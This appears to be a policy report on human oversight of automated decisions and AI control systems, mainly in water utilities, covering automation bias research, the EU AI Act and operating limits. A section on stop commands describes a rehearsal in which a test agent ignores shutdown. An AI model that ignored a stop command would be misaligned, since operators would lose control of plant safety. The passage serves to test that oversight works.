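German law does not require human judgment for every permit, however, because some are deemed granted if the authority does not respond in time. The amendments published by the Bundesrat set the usual waiting period at three months. One possible justification is that the authority's silence can only grant an application, whereas software can also refuse one, but this does not address the concerns of people downstream of a project approved this way.

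It also matters how easily someone can correct a mistake. If software wrongly refuses a discount, an official can usually correct this within weeks without harming any other household. Austria's approach, in which software decides first and a person steps in after an objection, therefore seems reasonable for discounts. It would work badly for river permits. The neighbours, a fishery and a drinking water supplier might all have the right to object, and if any one of them could cancel the permit without giving a reason, automation would save very little work. The farmer could not safely plant her crop until the period for objections had passed, and even then the authority might withdraw the permit.

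## Whether the official who signs really decides

Under the Austrian reform, a draft that software wrote counts as a human decision once an official has thoroughly examined and approved it. Other laws make a similar distinction, but a signature doesn't show how thoroughly the official examined the draft.

Suppose a utility's software recommends whether to grant each application for a social tariff, and one employee has to approve 300 files in a 7.5-hour day. She has at most 90 seconds per file on average. That is enough time to check that the income on the form matches the payslip, but hardly enough to read a letter explaining that the applicant lost his job last week, ask for proof and reconsider the result.

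Courts face similar pressure, and their human checks can fail even without AI to influence them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined debt cases in Los Angeles in which creditors asked for judgment against people who had not responded. Court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages. Trained law students who did the checks for the researchers took 14 minutes per file. In a sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. The court had rejected none of the 92 on these grounds.

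Meaningful human involvement is review by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adds that the person's involvement should improve the decisions and not be a formality. It recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation would treat the system as if it were running on its own.

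Even a reviewer with plenty of time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. She might approve a wrong refusal because the software suggested it, or miss a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

### How often people catch a wrong recommendation

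In an experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgment in the other 38, so the advice left them with nine more wrong answers. Time pressure did not make them give up correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

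In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture. When the algorithm was wrong in these rounds, they followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

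West Point teaches cadets to work with AI, which may explain the difference, although the public took the test three years earlier. Training does not seem to have made the cadets more willing to accept good advice. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 44% to 45% of the trials examined. This figure may overstate their distrust of the algorithm. Some people probably kept their first answer because they were sure of it.

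The most encouraging results come from the Los Angeles project. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 debt cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some worked alone, while others had a large language model assistant that recommended a finding on whether each legal requirement was met and quoted the relevant passages from the file.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students working alone, and about a quarter faster. They correctly accepted 91% of the files without a fatal defect, compared with 82% for unaided students. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. On six of the seven requirements, they improved slightly on the assistant's own accuracy.

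The quotations probably helped a lot, because checking a quoted sentence is much quicker than searching 55 pages for it. A tool for social tariffs could likewise show the line of the payslip it relied on. This would help less with a river permit, where the authority has to weigh interests as well as check facts.

Some reviewers follow advice selectively. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a model, and the researchers told them whether their model used gender and nationality or ignored both.

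The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair model and the discriminatory one, so their review did not stop the discriminatory model from influencing the results. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and participants overrode some of its advice to suit their own preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The OECD lists selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs, among the risks for civil servants who use AI.

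Participants also told Gaudeul and colleagues that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A utility could face the same problem if the employee who reviews discounts knows her manager wants to grant fewer.

Experienced judges, too, sometimes depart from what software recommends. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk assessment tool 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. In other studies in the review, judges often overrode the algorithm, and in one of them some judges did better than it did.

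The evidence for automation bias is weaker for people doing their own jobs. Of the experiments in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had little reason to take care. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. None of these experiments involved a water utility, so their percentages can't predict how a utility's staff would perform.

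### When checking makes the results worse

Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 tariff applications. Reviewers correct 40% of them, or 20, leaving 30. They also wrongly overturn 3% of the 950 correct results, which adds 28.5 new errors. The total after review is 58.5 errors, more than the 50 the model made alone.

The 3% rate of mistaken overrides matters because it applies to 19 times as many cases as the 40% correction rate. Reviewers who wrongly overturn 3% of the correct results must fix 57% of the model's errors to keep the total number of errors from rising. The table shows how the original reviewers would affect the accuracy of better and worse models.

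| Model's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

With these reviewers, checking reduces the number of errors only if the model gets more than about 7% of cases wrong. In practice, the reviewers' behaviour would change with the model's accuracy. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Reviewers of an excellent model might therefore overturn fewer correct results but also miss more of its rare mistakes.

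Adding up errors treats them all as equally bad, which they often aren't. If staff review only the refusals, an override can only give someone a discount. A few households above the income limit would pay less than they should, but a council might reasonably accept this to help those the model wrongly refused.

The calculation also works only for decisions that have a correct answer. For discretionary decisions, an auditor can count factual mistakes and overlooked objections, but these are only part of what a reviewer is supposed to judge.

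### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which can include AI used in credit scoring and public services. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Under Article 26(2), the deployer, such as a utility that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

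These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias should not fall on the provider, or at least not on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen design and instructions, but the utility controls workload, training and whether anyone has to answer for a bad decision, all of which can affect automation bias. A provider could therefore carefully warn an employee about over-reliance while her manager gives her 300 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2) can plausibly extend the duty to deployers such as the utility, although it does not mention automation bias.

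They also see a risk that providers will treat the duty as only a requirement to give notice. A warning on the screen may make a reviewer aware of the bias without reducing it. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, they think it should require measures that work. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the act refer to current research on automation bias.

It will be hard to prove that a provider or utility failed in this duty. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single decision rarely shows automation bias. An employee who approved a wrong refusal in 20 seconds may have deferred to the software or made the same mistake independently. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records and time stamps for signs of inattention.

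Article 14 may not apply to some systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, and no authority reviews this conclusion before the system goes on sale. One ground for this conclusion is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Busy staff may still use the system in ways the provider did not intend.

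Compliance with the AI Act would not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR either. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that, under the *SCHUFA* judgment, the answer depends on how decisively the machine's result shaped the outcome. A decision could still count as automated if trained staff who know about automation bias follow the score in almost every case.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

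Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and objects to their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the policies fail to protect anyone, make faulty algorithms look acceptable, give the public a "false sense of security" and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

A council might refuse to buy software that wrongly rejects one in 20 applicants. The vendor then points out that an employee will check every result, and the council agrees to buy it. The software is as faulty as before, but the vendor can now blame the employee for any mistake she misses.

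Green would shift the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm.

There is some evidence that human review can work. In the Los Angeles experiment, people made better and faster decisions when they could easily check the assistant's sources, and the West Point results suggest that training may help. These findings support particular designs, not every rule that requires human review. They are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, and the EU Policy Lab (2025) similarly concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

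Another reply is that officials do more than catch a model's mistakes. They can hear a fact the form had no place for, such as a burst garden pipe in a dispute over a sewage charge, and they can answer for the decision afterwards. An accuracy test may miss both benefits. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't help an applicant whose reviewer has 90 seconds and no authority to change the decision.

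Green's alternative also has drawbacks. Small utilities would probably have to share the work of evaluating a model, and a public review could become another formality. On balance, Green's objection is strong against laws that require a human reviewer but no proof that the review works, and much weaker against laws that require such proof.

### The Dutch register and the Avola tool

A register of algorithms can give the false sense of security that Green describes. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed Dutch city whose public register listed 18 systems in use. One was Avola, which helps caseworkers determine who is eligible for welfare benefits. The register emphasised that Avola does not decide automatically and that a caseworker has the final say.

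De Troya and colleagues call the statement about caseworkers' discretion a "comforting but shaky reassurance". The statement may be true, but a reader of the register cannot tell how much discretion caseworkers have in practice. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry did not show the conditions in which they decide. They might have little time, or have to justify every departure from Avola to a quality assurance team.

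The register also recorded that the city had assessed data protection and fundamental rights, but gave only a "yes" for each. City staff let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. Its answer to the question of how the city measured Avola's errors was that they happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city did not track error rates, so nobody could tell whether the caseworkers' review reduced mistakes or added to them.

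The researchers describe how this could harm an applicant. A database holds outdated information about her, Avola classifies her as ineligible, and the caseworker trusts the result because the tool "implements the law". She complains, but if staff handle each complaint separately and never look for patterns, the same fault can affect the next applicant.

This scenario is hypothetical. The study had eight participants, did not observe caseworkers at work, and found no evidence of rights violations. The study therefore shows what the register left out, but it does not show that Avola's caseworkers approve results without thinking.

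Avola is also a rule engine, which Rystrøm and colleagues would class as hand-coded, so experiments with learned models may not apply to it. The same researchers found that 41% of the public administration papers they examined drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support. Automation bias is still a plausible risk with Avola, because a caseworker may find it even harder to doubt a program that she believes contains the law.

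A water utility could easily publish a similar entry for its social tariff software, stating that "staff make all final decisions." Customers would learn much more if the utility also reported how many files each employee handles, how often staff overrule the software, and how often they are right to do so.

### Checks for a court or an auditor

The simplest evidence is a log of when each file was opened and closed. An average of 90 seconds per file does not prove that the review was a formality, because an employee might spend one minute on each of 290 routine files and 16 minutes on each of the other ten. An auditor should therefore check whether unusual files received more time. It would also help to time a few experienced staff as they carefully review a sample without a daily target.

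The reviewer needs the applicant's own documents and letters, not just a score. The EDPS wants systems to show how confident they are and explain how they reached a result. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while giving them evidence they could check reduced this problem. A link to the page showing an applicant's income may therefore help the reviewer more than a fluent paragraph about why she is ineligible.

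An auditor could check a reviewer's authority by asking what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the system. The EDPS notes that staff may be reluctant to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. Extra work can also discourage them. In an experiment reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took more effort. If a reviewer can agree with one click but needs a form and a supervisor's approval to disagree, the utility is encouraging agreement. It could instead ask for a one-line reason in both cases.

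Override records are useful only if someone finds out which overrides were right. In the example with 50 model errors, the reviewers changed 48.5 of 1,000 results, but only 20 of those changes were correct. An override rate of nearly 5% is therefore not enough to show healthy independence. A rate close to zero is also ambiguous, because the software may be right. A second team could make fresh decisions on a random sample of changed and unchanged files, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer.

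The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors. The utility inserts files with recommendations it knows are wrong and counts how many the reviewers catch. It also needs files with correct recommendations, to measure how often reviewers overturn those. Neither kind should lead to a real letter or bill. With only 50 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 40% in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 13 to 27, so small differences between employees may be due to chance.

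Staff attention may fade, so the utility should repeat the test after they have used the software for some months. Tech Policy Press likewise recommends testing whether users still detect failures after repeated exposure. For a discretionary permit, the planted error should be factual, such as a summary that leaves out a neighbour's objection.

A court that hears one household's case months later cannot run this test on the original decision, but it can ask for the logs and the results of earlier tests. If the authority has none, the court could adapt EDPS's presumption and treat the decision as fully automated unless the authority shows otherwise. This would go further than the EDPS paper, which expressly offers no legal interpretation. Putting the burden on the authority would still be fair, because the household cannot know whether anyone read its letter.

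## Control systems that act without approval of each step

Nobody could approve the commands of a modern water treatment plant one by one. K-water, a state-owned company that supplies drinking water in South Korea, runs software that controls eight treatment processes and makes new predictions every one to five minutes (Shin, 2025, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*). If each process gets one new setting every five minutes, the plant makes 2,304 changes a day. A person who did nothing else during a 12-hour shift would have 37.5 seconds to approve each change.

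Waiting for approval would also make some settings worse. Shin reports that operators who test the water, consult a reference table and set a chemical dose by hand take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change. By then, the muddy water that prompted the response is already well inside the plant.

Automatic control is much older than AI, but a learned model is harder to predict than a float switch that starts a pump, so people have to control it differently. They can approve operating limits, the bounds within which the system may act alone, and then check the results.

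### From a sensor to a dosing pump

When heavy rain turns a river brown, the treatment plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and sink. Too little coagulant leaves dirt in the water, where it can shield germs from the disinfectant, while too much wastes money and can leave residues.

K-water's system measures the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity. It then assigns the water to one of ten types, such as "heavy rainfall" or "excessive algae", and a model for that type predicts the dose. K-water builds the models from one to three years of plant records.

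Next, the software turns the prediction into a setting. If the model predicts 38 milligrams per litre and the approved maximum is 30, a well-designed system doses 30 and alerts an operator, because either the river water is worse than anyone planned for or the model is wrong. Another limit can restrict how fast the dose changes, so one bad reading cannot double it within a minute. A simple controller with hand-coded rules usually runs the dosing pump at the chosen rate.

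The plant then measures how cloudy the water is after the dirt has settled, and the system adjusts the dose. This check comes late because settling takes time. The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology has demonstrated a system that checks the dose earlier, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. Seven AI models predict the coagulant dose every hour, and the system tests it in a digital twin of the plant before using it on real water. The test can reveal a dose that works badly in the simulation, but it would probably miss a broken sensor that feeds false data to both the models and the twin.

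Finally, the system needs a safe fallback for when a sensor fails or the connection drops. It could hold the last good dose for ten minutes, then switch to the old reference table, then hand over to an operator. A sensor frozen on yesterday's clean-water reading is harder to spot than one that reads zero, and more dangerous, because every number on the screen looks normal while the dose stays too low. A second sensor or a laboratory sample would reveal the problem.

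### K-water's drinking water plants

K-water first tried its system at Hwaseong, a plant that can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. The pilot ended in April 2022, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. The company then extended the system to its 43 large plants. Shin puts the cost at $2.73 million for the pilot and $31.9 million for the expansion, and the savings at about $6.8 million a year. At that rate, the savings would cover both costs in roughly five years, excluding maintenance.

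The AI's choice of settings accounts for only half of the savings, with $1.94 million from chemicals and $1.44 million from electricity. Most of the rest comes from cheaper inspections, since vibration sensors can detect a failing motor before anyone inspects it. The savings are also partly a forecast. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an international certification scheme for infrastructure, describes a similar annual sum as projected.

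The Blue Dot Network credits Hwaseong with cuts of 10% in power and 14% in chemicals but does not state the baseline period, which matters because a plant needs more coagulant in a wet year than in a dry one. Shin reports a cut of only 4% when K-water first applied the technology to chemical dosing at Hwaseong, in 2019 and 2020. The system may have improved a great deal since then, or the river may have been cleaner during the later period. A fair test would run the AI and the operators' method in alternate weeks, or on two parallel treatment lines that receive the same water.

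The Hwaseong plant still has 25 employees, who work two shifts in teams of four, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's summary of a presentation on Hwaseong. The summary describes human involvement in the dosing rates as minimal. Such a team can respond to alarms, repair equipment and take over when the software cannot handle a situation. But because the team no longer chooses the dose, it may become slower to notice when the dose is wrong.

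### Results from sewage plants

Sewage plants blow air into tanks to supply oxygen to the microorganisms that clean the water. In a 2024 test, the South Korean company SK ecoplant let AI control the blowers at a plant with a capacity of 70,000 cubic metres a day. The blowers' energy use fell by about 37.2%, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*.

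Blowers account for 30% to 40% of such a plant's electricity, so the saving for the whole plant would be about 11% to 15%. The baseline was also easy to beat, because operators mostly leave blowers on a high setting, since it is hard to keep adjusting them around the clock. A conventional controller that slows the blowers when there is enough oxygen would save energy too, and the test does not show how much more the AI would save.

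A public programme in South Korea had more mixed results. The government spent over 60 billion won (about $43 million) on smart sewage plants at 17 sites, hoping to save electricity and chemicals. Using ministry data obtained by a member of parliament, 김 (2026) reported in *600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다* that five of the sites used more electricity or chemicals during the project. The ministry wrote guidelines for the programme in 2021 but set no performance standard.

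Higher consumption does not prove that the software failed, because a plant that received dirtier sewage might have needed more air to clean it. Without a standard, nobody can tell this apart from bad control. Neither these 17 sites nor one company's test of its own product provides much evidence of how well AI performs once a utility has agreed a baseline and a target, though it would be natural to trust the 17 sites more.

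### The law that governs operation

Water law mostly regulates results, and its limits on water quality apply whether a person, a float switch or a neural network chose the setting. A typical American plant that filters river water must keep cloudiness at or below 0.3 units in 95% of each month's readings and never let it exceed 1 unit. The disinfectant level in water entering the network may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. A discharge permit sets similar limits for treated sewage.

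A utility can seldom escape liability by blaming its equipment. In *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972), pumps at an English paper works should have stopped a tank of polluted water from overflowing, but leaves and brambles blocked them. The House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution of the river, although nobody had proved it negligent. A utility could expect to be held liable in the same way if its optimiser emptied the wrong tank.

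American discharge permits allow a defence for some exceptional incidents beyond the operator's control, but the defence does not cover operational error or careless operation. The permits also require the operator to run backup systems when they are needed to comply with the permit. A utility that could not run its plant without AI would be in a weak legal position.

The utility may be able to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract. Residents may also have a claim, because a new EU directive makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault if defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 injures people or damages their private property. A household whose cellar flooded would still have to show that the software was defective, which is difficult without the logs.

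Operator certification is the part of water law that most directly concerns who makes decisions. Under federal guidelines from 1999, American states must require certification for staff at public drinking water systems who make process decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health. A certified operator must also be available on every shift. States have their own certification rules for sewage plants.

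Because software cannot take the certification exam, the guidelines could be read as requiring a certified operator to approve any significant dose, which would make systems like K-water's unlawful in practice. The more workable reading is that the operator makes the decision by approving the operating limits and staying in charge of the plant. This resembles the Austrian rule that an official can approve a program in advance. Both approaches share a weakness, because the person giving approval has to understand the system well enough to predict what it will do.

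Cooper (2024), in *Laws and Ethics of Using AI in Utility Operations and Management*, presented responses from the regulators of all 50 states on AI in the work of certified operators. Twenty-three states had AI laws in force or pending when he wrote the summary of this talk in September 2023. His distinction between software that predicts which pipe will fail and software that controls chemical dosing is still useful. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came before agents that can carry out long tasks alone.

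Newton argues in *Building The Augmented Operator* (2026) that utilities should keep their certified operators and train them to supervise automation and question models' recommendations. This is a trade columnist's advice, so a utility cannot use it to determine what its state regulator will accept.

### When a water system is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists safety components in the supply of water as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this category to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could physically harm people or damage property. Under the draft guidelines, the utility must also be a "critical entity", an organisation that its government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical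 Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same software falls outside the category if a utility without this designation uses it.

An energy-saving optimiser is usually not high-risk, because the draft excludes systems that only improve efficiency or cut costs. The exclusion is easy to apply if the optimiser recommends a pump schedule and separate controls keep the pressure safe. It is harder to apply if the optimiser runs the pumps directly and nothing else would stop it from emptying a tank that firefighters rely on.

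In the draft's traffic examples, software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but software that only analyses traffic flow is not. Under the draft, it also matters whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. An optimiser with direct control and no backup should therefore probably count as a safety component, even if the vendor sells it to save electricity. This creates a sensible incentive to add a separate low-level cut-off, which would make the tank safer and could take the optimiser out of the high-risk category.

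It is less clear whether the category covers chemical dosing. The draft concentrates on protecting the infrastructure, whereas chlorine protects the people who drink the water. One of the draft's two water examples, an AI pressure sensor, fits the wording much better. But a wrong chlorine dose could make thousands of people ill, and the category exists to prevent large-scale harm to life and health, so it would be odd to include the sensor and exclude chlorine dosing.

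A sewage plant can fall within "supply of water", because the draft expressly includes collecting and treating waste water, but the draft's only sewage example is a system that predicts overflows affecting drinking water. A system that keeps sewage out of people's homes probably qualifies too, since it prevents physical damage to property, but one that protects only fish may not. SK ecoplant's blower control would not qualify, because it is an energy-saving measure, unless the plant also relied on it to protect against some physical danger.

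The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk duties for systems on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety legislation has until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament. For those products, the amendment also excludes AI used solely to optimise performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The same exception would make sense for AI that only optimises the performance of pumps.

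According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A municipal water department could therefore have to upgrade a system that a private operator could leave unchanged. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

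Residents gain little from the high-risk label. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but this right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure. Public bodies must assess how other high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure systems from this requirement too.

### South Korea's two rules

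South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, names drinking water production as a field in which AI can be "high-impact" if it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Businesses responsible for such AI must manage its risks, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep records. They must also plan how to explain its results as far as is technically feasible.

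The Korean act does not require a person to approve each dose. Some waterworks only run software that another company supplies, so they may not count as responsible businesses. The act's list covers drinking water production but not sewage treatment, so it is narrower here than the European draft.

Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration bars fully automated decisions where an authority has discretion. It does not stop the dosing software at Hwaseong from choosing among many lawful doses, because the choice of dose does not determine anyone's legal position. If the company using the software had a discretionary public power to waive a small charge, it could not let software make that decision. A wrong dose could do far more harm than a wrong waiver, but South Korea addresses that danger by supervising the system and reserves the ban for decisions about people's rights.

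The two laws can also overlap. The AI Basic Act's list of high-impact uses includes decisions by public bodies on who qualifies for a public service and what users must pay. AI that decides on a water discount could therefore be high-impact and also need an act of parliament to authorise it.

### When an overflow rule becomes a policy

This division works well as long as operating choices affect everyone in much the same way. Suppose a sewer network can release surplus storm water through an east or a west outlet, and either may flood nearby cellars. Over 30 storms, the optimiser uses the west outlet 27 times. Each release is an operating choice, but together they amount to a policy of protecting the east.

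The water may go to the west because the district lies lower or has smaller pipes, so the pattern alone does not prove that anyone favoured the east. The utility can check this by rerunning the 30 storms in its network model with the same weight on a flooded cellar in either district. If the water still goes to the west in 18 storms, the hydraulics explain those 18, and the optimiser's objective explains the other nine.

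An objective that looks neutral can lead the software to favour a richer district, even if nobody intended it. If the software minimises the cost of flood damage, and a flooded cellar costs €20,000 in the richer east and €10,000 in the west, it will spare the east whenever the number of cellars is similar. An engineer may have chosen money as the measure simply because insurers publish the figures.

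There are reasonable arguments for minimising total damage, and in some places a council could lawfully adopt that aim. But an engineer tuning the software should not make that choice alone. Residents in the west cannot realistically challenge a release at 3 a.m., so they need a chance to object to the rule before the utility adopts it. The utility should also publish how often the software used each outlet and how often it had a safe alternative, so that residents know how the rule affects them.

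### Who sets the limits

Different operating limits call for different people. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of limit | Example | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Disinfectant stays above the level the law requires | The legislature or regulator |
| Safety margin | The coagulant dose changes by at most 10% in five minutes | A certified operator or responsible engineer |
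| Sharing of harm | No outlet takes more than ten avoidable spills a year | The council, board or regulator, after hearing residents |
| Powers of an agent | It may reschedule pumps but not send notices to customers | The utility's management |

A vendor can propose these limits but should not approve them. Staff on shift should be able to tighten a limit immediately, for example when a sensor looks unreliable. Loosening a limit should require the agreement of whoever approved it, except in an emergency that the utility has defined beforehand.

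Limits on single commands are not enough, because many small steps can add up. If the dose may rise by 10% every five minutes, it can more than triple in an hour without breaking that rule. The system also needs an absolute maximum and a limit on the total change before an operator has to review it. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) similarly proposes that telecoms network operators cap what an agent can do before a person signs off.

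### What a stop command must reach

Pressing "stop" may end the agent's current task but leave its earlier instructions in place. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 column also by Tsipursky, makes this point in its title. In a water network, pending tasks could include queued commands, a pump schedule already loaded for the night, and work the agent has passed to other agents. Some of these may be on the vendor's servers, where the utility's own switch has no effect.

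The plant must keep running when the AI is stopped. If the dosing pump shuts down with the AI, untreated water may reach the filters. The stop command should cancel the AI's instructions, block new ones and switch each pump and valve to its fallback setting. These settings may differ between devices. For example, a dosing pump might continue at a fixed rate, while an overflow gate returns to a hand-coded rule.

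A test should also cover failure of the stop command. Staff could have a test agent ignore the command, then try to cut off its access another way, such as by cancelling its passwords or turning a switch at the pump to manual. They should time how long this takes and check the next morning that no old command has run. The utility can rehearse most of this on a digital twin, but a twin cannot show whether the manual switch has rusted or whether anyone on the night shift remembers how to set the dose from the reference table.

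## A worked example: deciding on a hosepipe ban with AI

In England and Wales, a water company can order customers to stop using hosepipes by imposing a temporary use ban, the official name for a hosepipe ban. Companies used this power widely in 2026, when England had its driest July on record, according to the Environment Agency's *Why do we have hosepipe bans during a drought* (2025, since updated). The agency's *Dry weather and drought in England* (2026) reports that bans still affected around 30 million people at the start of October.

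### The power and its limits

Section 76 of the *Water Industry Act 1991* lets a company ban any of 11 uses of its water if it thinks it has, or may have, a serious shortage of water for distribution. These uses include watering a garden or washing a private car with a hosepipe, and filling a domestic paddling pool, though people may still fill one with buckets of tap water. The company does not need a minister's permission. Breaking the ban is a criminal offence, with a fine of up to £1,000.

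Before the ban starts, the company must publish the ban's terms on its website and in at least two newspapers that circulate in the area. The notice must explain how to make representations (comments) about the proposed ban. If the company skips this procedure, the ban has no effect. Under section 76B of the *Water Industry Act 1991*, the company must give notice in the same way whenever it varies the ban, so software could not lawfully tighten and loosen a ban each day as the forecast changed. Lifting a ban is quicker and can take effect as soon as the first notice is published.

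The section sets no minimum period for comments. In Thames Water's *Legal notice* (2026), the deadline was 23:59 on 22 July and the ban began at 00:01 on 23 July. Affinity Water's *Statutory Notice* (2026) invited comments until the end of 16 July, and its ban began just after midnight. Both companies promised a further notice if comments led them to change the terms, and they could read comments as they arrived. But they would not have had time before the ban to properly consider an email sent on the last evening. Since the Act provides for representations, a court would probably expect the company to consider them conscientiously. A deadline a few days earlier would make that much easier to prove.

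### Who does what

This example uses an invented water company, with invented staff, software and figures, but the dates and procedure are taken from Thames Water. The invented company supplies 2 million people in six zones, and its board has authorised the director of water resources to decide on hosepipe bans.

| Step | What AI may do | What a named person must do | Record | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
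| Drought plan | Replay past droughts to test possible triggers | The chair signs the aims, triggers and exceptions that the board adopted | Published plan and board minutes | The software uses a trigger that is not in the plan |
| Forecast | Simulate demand and reservoir storage | The chief hydrologist checks the data and signs the forecast | Inputs, model version and full range of results | A single number with no range |
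| Options | Search combinations of uses, zones and dates | The director picks a shortlist that includes no ban | Shortlist, with reasons for leaving others out | Every option is a ban |
| Publication | Draft a plain summary | The hydrologist checks every figure | Dated web page and newspaper notices | The published figures come from a different run |
| Representations | Transcribe calls and group identical letters | The customer manager reads and answers the arguments | Log of who read what, and when | Entries dated after the decision |
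| Decision | Assemble the file, then draft the notice | The director decides and writes her reasons | Signed note | The reasons repeat the software's recommendation word for word |
| Monitoring and lifting | Update the forecast and estimate the savings | The director reviews the ban every two weeks | Dated reviews | No review since the ban began |

### Exceptions that no forecast can settle

Every water company must prepare and publish a drought plan, which covers how it will restrain demand, find more water and monitor the effects. According to a barrister's summary in 6 Pump Court's *Environmental Law News Update* (2026), including a measure in the plan does not authorise its use. Suppose the invented plan says the company will consider a ban when the chance of a serious shortage exceeds 10%. Passing that threshold does not start a ban automatically, because the director must still decide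 whether to impose one.

The plan is also the best place to settle the exceptions, while there is time to argue about them. Some are set by the *Water Use (Temporary Bans) Order 2010*. A company cannot stop people topping up a pond with fish in it, for example. Others are each company's own choice, and they vary. Thames Water lets customers water new turf for 28 days, but only if a business laid it. Affinity Water allows four weeks for turf laid at home before the ban, if a watering can is not a reasonable alternative. Essex & Suffolk Water limits its exceptions to cases where other methods would not be reasonably practicable. Someone who laid their own lawn a week before a ban could therefore commit an offence by watering it with a hosepipe in one part of London but not in another.

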